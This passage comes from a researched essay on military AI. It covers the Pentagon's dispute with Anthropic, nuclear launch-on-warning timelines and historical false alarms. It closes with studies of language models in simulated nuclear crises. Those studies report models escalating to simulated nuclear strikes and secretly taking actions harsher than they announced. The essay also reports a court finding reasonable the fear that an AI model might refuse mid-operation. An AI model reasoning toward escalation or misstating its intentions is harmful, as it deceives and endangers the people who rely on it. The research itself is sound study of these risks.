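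Maven has spread faster. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, though that estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Probasco found that Maven's early success depended on officers who understood fighting, AI and government contracts, a rare combination. Slow adoption therefore seems to hold back most military software, but adoption can speed up during a war when a tool already works.

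### American rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration) issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban them, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

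The 2023 version exempts some weapons from that review. One exemption covers supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and other objects when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March 2026 that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk.

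The Pentagon's wider policy is to move faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to embrace AI as though the country were at war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). CSIS reports that in March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a permanent budget programme and called for AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's command network.

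### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Its contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for any lawful use.

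During the negotiations, Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down missiles flying toward the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles, while The Philadelphia Inquirer dates it to January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. Officials claimed Amodei told the Pentagon to call Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

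Michael's later account supports the company on the main point. In a podcast reported by The Republic, he described a hypothetical in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and said that Anthropic offered an exception for it and another for a drone swarm. He rejected case-by-case exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. So both sides seem to agree that Claude could have helped with missile defence, and they disagreed over who should decide about future cases.

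Michael chose examples in which automation is easiest to justify. He argued that an autonomous interception in space carries little risk, and asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep on their base. Both resemble defences navies have used for decades. Existing systems carry out interceptions with purpose-built software, and it is unclear what a language model would add. Automation is harder to justify for weapons that search for people, and Amodei argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for them. He did not rule them out permanently, and said they might prove critical to national defence.

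In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to give up its limits, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred the company from defence work. A federal court in California ruled against one designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The court considered Anthropic's lack of harmful intent irrelevant and found the fear reasonable, partly because Claude had already refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

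The Pentagon has reason to fear software that may refuse an order in the middle of a battle, because the commander has lost some effective control of it, even if the refusal reflects a company's ethical concerns. But the ruling lets the government treat a supplier's limits on automation as a security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason not to set any.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A victory would help Anthropic but do little to limit what the military can automate, because Google, OpenAI and xAI have already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

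## Nuclear warning times and false alarms

In Emil Michael's hypothetical, the United States has 90 seconds to shoot down a missile. A president deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons in return would have longer, but still only minutes. Firing an interceptor by mistake does little harm, but a president who launched a nuclear strike in response to a false warning would start a nuclear war.

### From launch to order

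The most detailed public timeline comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of American launch procedures. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) assumes that Russia fires long-range ballistic missiles and that the president orders a response before they land.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket exhaust and alerts warning teams |
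| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat, the options and the likely deaths in Russia |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
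| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses, the Pentagon checks the president's identity with secret codes, and the order goes out |
| 20–22 | Crews verify the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has about seven minutes to think, and most of that time may pass before the radars confirm what the satellite detected. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) allow somewhat less than 10 minutes for absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, allows two or three at best. All three estimates assume roughly the same half hour in total but differ on how much of it the other steps would take. Nobody has timed the process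 in a real attack, and Blair notes that even in exercises, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time.

A human is in the loop throughout, since no missile leaves its silo without the president's order. But like the grid operator, the president would have little time and only a summary to go on.

### Shorter flights

A submarine can fire from much closer to the United States than Russia is. For short distances, a missile's flight time in seconds is roughly the square root of twice the distance in metres divided by 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity. A missile fired from 1,500 kilometres away would take about nine minutes to arrive, or perhaps ten or eleven including the climb under power. By then, on Blair's timeline, the president would have only just heard the options. In the 1960s, American radars could give three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off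 the coast, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents.

India and Pakistan have even less time. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, so a missile would take a little over six minutes to fly between them, or seven to eight including the climb. Neither government could complete anything like the American sequence before impact. They could fire on a warning they had barely checked, authorise local commanders to fire, or wait for the first explosions. India has promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, which is compatible with waiting, while Pakistan has made no such promise.

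In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan after a few minutes. Pakistan tracked it and did not fire back. That restraint is encouraging, but the incident involved a single missile in peacetime.

Warheads from ordinary intercontinental missiles already travel at more than 20 times the speed of sound, so the speed of hypersonic weapons is not new, although they are often said to leave leaders no time. Satellites can also detect the rocket that launches a hypersonic glider, but ground radars detect the glider later than a ballistic warhead because it flies lower. The glider can also turn, so nobody can be sure where it will land. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the United States has closed some of its south-facing radars, which leaves it more exposed to weapons approaching from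 the south.

Cruise missiles are slow, but Blair thinks that stealthy ones fired from submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. That could leave leaders with no warning, which weakens the case for launch on warning. Neither kind of weapon makes it easier to find a missile submarine at sea.

### Why fire before the missiles land

Launch on warning appeals mainly to countries that keep missiles in fixed silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, explains why. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and return. But an attacker knows where the silos are, and nobody can move the missiles inside or recall them after launch. If warheads are approaching the silos, the president has to launch the missiles within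 minutes or risk losing them.

Leaders are also vulnerable to attack, and a president who expects to die or lose contact with the forces may fear that waiting means never getting an order out. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Soviet leaders also feared being unable to give the order, so they built Perimeter, a dead hand system.

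A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, released by the National Security Archive (2019), called firing on warning "the best military answer" to submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The option entered the official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

Chambers and colleagues argue that in most circumstances a president would not feel much pressure to launch on warning. If Russia attacked a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other land-based missiles. If Russia attacked all of them, American submarines could still retaliate, so the researchers consider such an attack extremely unlikely. They also say that successive administrations have chosen not to rely on launch on warning, and that a president can always wait. Their study drew on 33 interviews, mostly with current and former officials, so the researchers are well informed about how the system is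 supposed to work but may trust it too much.

Procedures can create unintended pressure. Blair argued that safeguards such as waiting for confirmation of an attack weakened once launch on warning became part of war planning. Chambers and colleagues report that officers have made the scripts for emergency calls more conversational and less interrogative, and that exercises now focus less on an all-out attack. These improvements suggest that the earlier scripts and exercises steered presidents toward a quick choice.

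Outsiders cannot determine what the United States would do, because it keeps its plans deliberately ambiguous. Sources also define terms differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses "launch under attack" to mean firing before the enemy's missiles land, while Hays uses it to mean firing after the first ones have exploded.

### What caused the false alarms

In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. Officers soon realised the report was false. By the usual account, they doubted it partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

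On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, and at other command posts. A simulated attack meant for testing the system had got into the live displays. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers had noticed inconsistencies. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. A conference of officers dismissed the attack in under six minutes, without involving the president. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

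Three more alarms followed within ten days in 1980. NORAD's computers continually sent other command posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally a row of zeros. A faulty minicomputer began putting random 2s among the zeros. The first alarm, on 28 May, lasted six seconds.

The second was more serious. On 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 missiles and then 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, bomber crews had orders to start their engines in less than two minutes. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed. The duty officers suspected an error from the start, because the radar and satellite readings on the same boards showed no attack. It still took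 32 minutes to end the emergency conference. Engineers then installed a program to catch the error, but the program missed it when it recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though they could not make it fail again in tests.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, by Michael Depp and Paul Scharre in War on the Rocks, gives two reasons for his doubt: five missiles were suspiciously few for an attack, and the ground radars had not detected them.

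On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended when the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

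In each case, people caught the mistake by checking the alarm against other evidence, such as another kind of sensor or the rocket's path. American procedure now requires that two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, both detect an attack before officers treat it as a viable threat.

### How close the alarms came to war

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because people had overridden the computer's mistake. Chambers and colleagues say that officers identified every past false warning of a missile attack before a president had to decide whether to launch. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim* also rejects the idea that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 nearly led to war.

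The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his views. He thinks officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been more tense. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting design faults. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Five weeks before the November 1979 alarm, a radar in Oregon had mistaken an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive.

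An American alarm could also have frightened the Soviets. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American crews preparing for war and do the same, starting a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Accounts of the 1979 false alarm conflict on basic facts. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's six-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with another National Security Archive publication, which states that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the warning appeared.

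Sources disagree on the date of the most famous story. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly took a call at 3 a.m. about 2,200 Soviet missiles and was a minute from telephoning the president when another call cancelled the alarm. The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the false displays that night included 2,020 missiles of one kind and 200 of another, for a total of 2,220.

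Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but would fix the problems with "a minimum of publicity", so public reassurances from that period deserve some scepticism. But nothing in these records shows that an American president was about to order a launch in 1979 or 1980. Petrov's role is harder to judge. His superiors would also have had reason to wait for radar confirmation, and he may not have been the last person who could have stopped a launch.

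All five episodes ended peacefully, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had carried a 10% chance of war, there would still have been a 59% chance of all five ending peacefully.

### What an alarm tells a president

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any one year is 1 in 1,000, and the warning system never misses a real attack but produces one serious false alarm every five years. These numbers are invented for illustration. Over 1,000 years, there would be one real alarm and 200 false ones, so the chance that an alarm meant an attack would be 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

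The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, as well as on how good the warning system is. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how much new evidence should change a belief.

| Chance of attack in a year | One false alarm every 5 years | One false alarm every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10, during a crisis | 33% | 83% |

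If false alarms fell tenfold, an alarm in an ordinary year would still be false about 95% of the time. A crisis that raised the chance of attack to 10% would make a much bigger difference, because an alarm from the original system would then have a 33% chance of being real.

The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate based on known incidents. The years 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 each had at least one well-known alarm, or about one year in seven for the two countries together, though others may remain secret. The chance of attack is much harder to estimate because it depends on what a rival's leaders are thinking.

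A crisis could also produce more false alarms. Chambers and colleagues warn that fighting may damage the sensors and hackers might feed them false data. If the original system produced a false alarm every year during the crisis, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 33% to about 9%, even though leaders would be most inclined to believe the system then.

### Whether better warning would buy time

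Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could reduce false alarms by comparing a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles and by detecting when a sensor is malfunctioning. Developers are already working on such tools. Hays argues that clearer warnings would give leaders more time to confer.

The possible gain in time is small, however. On Blair's timeline, satellites detect the launch after one minute and the warning teams report after four. Software that made the assessment instantly would save three minutes and extend the president's deliberation from seven minutes to ten. That would be valuable, but Chambers and colleagues expect greater benefits from spotting launch preparations and from assessing the damage faster after an attack.

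More reliable warning could also encourage leaders to fire sooner. Suppose the present system gives a false alarm every five years, and leaders distrust it so much that they would launch in response to only 1 in 1,000 of them. That means an average of one mistaken launch every 5,000 years. If AI cut false alarms to one every 50 years, but leaders trusted it enough to launch in response to 1 in 20, there would be one mistaken launch every 1,000 years. Mistaken launches would be five times more likely because leaders would be 50 times more likely to launch in response to each false alarm. If that likelihood rose less than tenfold, the danger would fall. Research on automation bias suggests that people check reliable machines less carefully.

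Brown worried about the opposite mistake, and wrote to Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. This is a serious concern for a country that plans to launch on warning, and fewer false alarms would help. A country that can wait before responding has less to fear from ignoring an alarm at first.

It would also be hard to know whether to trust an AI. Developers can train it on thousands of missile tests and space launches, so it could learn to recognise a missile, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack for it to learn from. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that an AI may lack.

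An AI could be trained on simulated attacks instead of real ones, but such an AI might have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because the alarm was itself a simulation. The 1979 display showed a recognisable attack pattern, whereas the random numbers of 1980 looked odd, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

Engineers would have to test a warning system for about 150 years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it produces fewer than one every 50 years. They could replay old recordings, but those came from older sensors and contain no attacks.

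A warning system's design may matter more than its accuracy. Officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 because they could see that the satellites and radars did not support the alarm. An AI that merged all the sensor data into a single estimate, such as "94% likely to be an attack", could hide that kind of disagreement. Depp and Scharre suggest requiring agreement between two AI systems built with different algorithms and trained on different data. This would help only if the two made different mistakes, and both might learn the same wrong lesson from exercises. It would be safer to keep the raw readings on the screen as well.

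### Waiting until an attack lands

A government could avoid much of this problem by giving up launch on warning and relying on its submarines to retaliate. If nothing explodes, leaders know within the hour that the alarm was false, and they haven't launched any missiles. If the attack is real, enough submarines survive to respond, and the president can take hours or days to decide. Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists, among others, have argued for this change.

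The United States could stop relying on launch on warning in several ways. It could keep its missiles ready but adopt a policy, secret or public, of never firing them on warning alone. It could physically alter them so that they take hours or days to launch, which specialists call de-alerting. Or it could scrap its silo-based missiles.

Chambers and colleagues reject all of these. They argue that in a crisis each side would race to make its de-alerted missiles ready, and Russia might attack before the United States had finished. Crews would also lose their skills without daily readiness. A 2010 government review and a commission led by former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger also warned of a race to re-alert. In 2009 the commission recommended giving presidents more time to decide instead of de-alerting missiles. Perry later became a prominent critic of keeping land-based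 missiles ready to launch.

These are strong objections to de-alerting, but they do not apply to a policy of waiting, which would leave the missiles ready and the crews trained. Against that policy, Chambers and colleagues argue that an attacker is less likely to strike if it cannot be sure of catching the missiles in their silos. They are right, but they also maintain that submarines already make a disarming strike on the United States almost hopeless. If so, launch on warning adds little deterrence while keeping some risk of accidental war. Their best reply would be that even a little deterrence matters when a country's survival is at stake, and that better sensors might one day make submarines easier to find.

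They have a better case against scrapping the silos. Without the silos, an attacker could try to destroy the American nuclear force by hitting a few bases and submarines instead of hundreds of scattered targets.

Russia is also unlikely to follow, since it relies heavily on land-based missiles and has shown little interest in a joint agreement. The United States could still change its own policy, but the danger of a mistaken Russian launch would remain.

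Waiting would make communications more important. Someone with authority to give the order would have to survive, and the order would have to reach submarines underwater, which listen for very low-frequency radio signals from specially equipped aircraft. Leaders would also need to know what had exploded and where, and Hays reports that work to modernise the sensors for this has lagged. Chambers and colleagues also want tougher communications, because a president who expects to stay in contact has less reason to hurry. A government prepared to wait would gain much less from a faster warning system, so it would have less reason to let a machine assess the attack.

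## AI in nuclear command today, and how models behave in simulated crises

No government has announced that it lets AI decide whether a nuclear attack is under way or how to respond to one. But AI is starting to be used in work that supports those decisions, and most public information about this comes from the United States.

### What AI does in American NC3

Hays explains that every part of American NC3, from the warning sensors to the links that carry launch orders, has to satisfy two rules. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. An AI that helps with one rule can undermine the other. For example, a security program that blocks suspicious messages makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it might also block a genuine order.

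The most specific public evidence concerns missile warning. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project shows that machine learning filters what nuclear warning crews see today.

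The US military uses AI to analyse intelligence in conventional war, as it did in Iran. Nuclear planners rely on many of the same satellites and agencies, so they probably already receive some intelligence that AI has sorted, though this is an inference. If so, an AI's mistake could reach a nuclear assessment even if NC3 contained no AI. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as an example of the danger of trusting AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

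The record on AI in nuclear planning consists mostly of intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". That could include nuclear planning, which matches weapons to targets and revises the president's options as a crisis changes. But Cotton also said that he needed data scientists and better computing platforms, and that there was a gap to bridge before AI could enter the nuclear systems, which suggests that they contained little AI at the time. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, also included AI in the modernisation programme he described at the command's 2026 symposium, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that the command is now recruiting companies and universities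 for an "NC3 Innovation Alliance", but the notice describes NC3 technology in general.

Many of the communication links are analogue, and the United States is only now replacing them with digital ones. AI could help route messages around damaged or jammed links, but this is still a proposal and no such use has been documented. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine, or the principle that people must act to carry it out.

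Cyber defence is the one area where informed outsiders describe current progress, as Paul Scharre and Michael Depp did in a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks. The need for it is growing because digital equipment is open to attacks that the old analogue equipment was not.

Maintenance is probably the least controversial use of AI in nuclear command. The US Air Force already uses machine learning to predict part failures on many of its aircraft. It would be natural to do the same for nuclear bombers and the planes that relay launch orders, but it is less clear whether the Air Force has done so.

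### Finding missiles before they launch

Scharre and Depp said in the same interview that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. Yet The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* used government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering systems meant to predict and prevent a nuclear launch.

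The military calls these operations "left of launch", because they come before the launch on a left-to-right timeline. They can include hacking a missile's control system, jamming its communications or bombing its launcher. According to The New Republic, the term seems to have first appeared in public in a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence. In 2017, The New York Times reported that the United States had been trying to sabotage North Korean missile tests with cyber and electronic attacks, though analysts disagreed about whether the attacks had caused the tests to fail.

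Both accounts can be right, because a program that searches satellite images for missile trucks belongs to intelligence or missile defence rather than NC3. The Pentagon can therefore give AI in NC3 a low priority while spending heavily on AI that threatens another country's nuclear weapons. A promise to keep humans in control of American nuclear weapons would not cover such a program.

That program could still make nuclear war more likely because of how an opponent might react. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles on trucks, and its enemy can find and destroy 40 of them before launch. Sixty survive, which is plenty to retaliate with. If better software raises the number destroyed to 95, only five survive, and missile defences might stop those. In a crisis, the country's leaders would have a reason to fire before they lost their missiles. They might also adopt launch on warning or authorise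 local commanders to fire.

They could do all this even if the software did not work, because they would be acting on what they fear. The enemy would find it hard to reassure them because it could not prove that it had no way into their computers. If it did have one, it would keep it secret so that they could not fix the flaw.

A prediction is also harder to check than a detection. Radar can confirm or refute a satellite's report of a launch within minutes, but a prediction that a leader is about to order a launch may be impossible to check until the missiles fly. The signs a program looks for can also be ambiguous. A country that fears an attack will move its missile trucks out of their bases to protect them, and it would do the same before launching an attack of its own. If an enemy's program classifies this as preparation for a launch, the enemy may carry out the strike the country feared.

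However, if a small nuclear power really were about to fire, disabling its missiles could save millions of lives, and a cyberattack might do so without killing anyone. The attacker would also have reason to hesitate, because it would have to disable nearly every missile, and even one missile left working could destroy a city. That risk discourages a surprise attack on a large arsenal, but it would deter a leader less in a crisis, when they already expect war.

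The same technology might eventually threaten submarines. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide. If that happened, the best argument for waiting until an attack lands before retaliating would fail, because it depends on submarines surviving.

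### Russia and China

Outsiders know far less about how Russia and China use AI in their nuclear systems. Russia inherited some automation from the Soviet Union, and ChinaTalk's interview includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command while the United States does not. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to navigate long distances by itself. Poseidon is not evidence that Russia has let AI decide when to use nuclear weapons, because steering a weapon is a separate task from deciding to use it.

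China is still building much of its early-warning system. President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping with it, and the Pentagon believes that China is preparing to adopt a launch-on-warning posture. China has less old equipment to work around than the United States, so it could use machine learning in early warning sooner, though this is an inference and does not show what China has built. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not restrict AI in warning, intelligence or planning.

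This secrecy could also encourage automation because each government has to guess what its rivals have automated, as in the game between countries A and B.

### Whether AI belongs in NC3 at all

Strategic Command's main argument for AI is that it would save time and reduce workload. In a crisis, sensors and agencies produce more information than analysts can read, and software that sorts it would leave more of the president's few minutes for thinking. Agahi accepts this benefit but notes that more information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. For example, an adviser who brings the president 50 relevant reports instead of five may make the choice harder.

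Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, is an unusual sceptic of AI in nuclear command because he ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2019, he said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that he hesitated over nuclear command and control, which he described as the ultimate human decision. A country can survive a mistake in most military work but might not survive one in nuclear command, so his concern applies even if AI performs every task as well as people do.

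Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who studies cyber and nuclear policy, has proposed weighing the risks and benefits of each use of AI separately. If an AI wrongly predicts that a radar part will fail, a technician wastes an afternoon, but if it wrongly identifies an attack, the president may have minutes to discover the error. Considering each use separately removes much of the disagreement, because someone who shares Shanahan's fear could accept AI for predicting part failures and still reject it for identifying attacks.

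The hard cases are those where AI only informs the decision. Suppose a planning program gives the president three options, all of them nuclear strikes, because its designers never told it to include waiting. The president would still choose, but only from what the program had left in, like the grid operator with her three plans. Supporters can answer that human planners also leave things out, and that a program might produce smaller or less deadly options in time for the president to consider them. That could be an improvement, but people would need enough time to check the options, and AI is attractive here because they have so little time.

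Another argument for including AI is that the United States is already rebuilding NC3, and adding AI now is easier than adding it later. Hays broadly supports including it if it makes the system more resilient, keeps humans in meaningful control and preserves stability between nuclear powers. But he also reports that responsibility for the work is divided among several organisations. This is a reason for caution, because faults often appear where one organisation's equipment connects to another's. Changing many parts at once also makes a fault harder to trace.

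Supporters also warn that rivals may adopt AI first. This argument is stronger for conventional war than for nuclear command, because American submarines could retaliate just as well even if China processed a warning two minutes faster. A country whose missiles are easy to find gains more from speed, which is one reason Russia and China might see the question differently.

### Early wargames with language models

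Language models could influence nuclear decisions long before anyone gives them a formal role, because analysts and officers can ask them for advice. Researchers have therefore put the models in simulated crises to see what they recommend.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published one of the first such studies in 2024. Five language models each ran all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly, and some built up arms against one another. Nuclear attacks were rare except with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to behave as a safe assistant. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." A policy brief by the same team for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mentions an earlier study, from 2021, in which wargames that relied heavily on computers were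 more likely to lead to nuclear use.

Rivera's study had no human players, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The players had no nuclear options. The models and the experts chose fairly similar actions, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes in the scenario altered their choices. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

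### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known test of newer models. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two opposing fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

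The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intended action. It then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each action but not its place on the scale.

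The country that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, while 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the country with more territory won. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose to signal nuclear readiness or take any stronger action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps more aggressive. The program did not tell the opponent that this was an accident.

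The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95%) involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. The share with an actual simulated strike may be lower, because the figure includes games with any action at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the higher levels are only threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a country threatened strategic attack although neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

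The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, a much milder finding. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the number for signalling and threats. Axios' headline, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), refers to nuclear use.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games, but only Gemini chose it, by the fourth turn of a game in which the prompt warned of an imminent enemy strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final warning in one and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the game's accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

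### What the models wrote

Deadlines made the largest difference to GPT-5.2. Without one, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all its games and won 75% of them. In a contest over minerals, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won.

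In another game, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini and facing the overthrow of its government. It described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, because its threats had often gone further than its actions.

Claude's announcements usually matched its actions when little was at stake. Once it chose stronger actions, it did more than it had announced 60% to 70% of the time. It repeatedly threatened to destroy cities but never did. Claude received the same warning of an imminent strike that preceded Gemini's all-out attack. It noted that the intelligence had gaps and that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It first pulled its forces back and later won the game.

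Gemini matched its announcements only half the time. It also threatened the enemy's population directly, writing that "we either win together or perish together".

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats rarely worked. After one side reached the level of a limited strike, the other backed down in 18% of cases, or 14% by a different count in the same paper.

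### How much the rules explain

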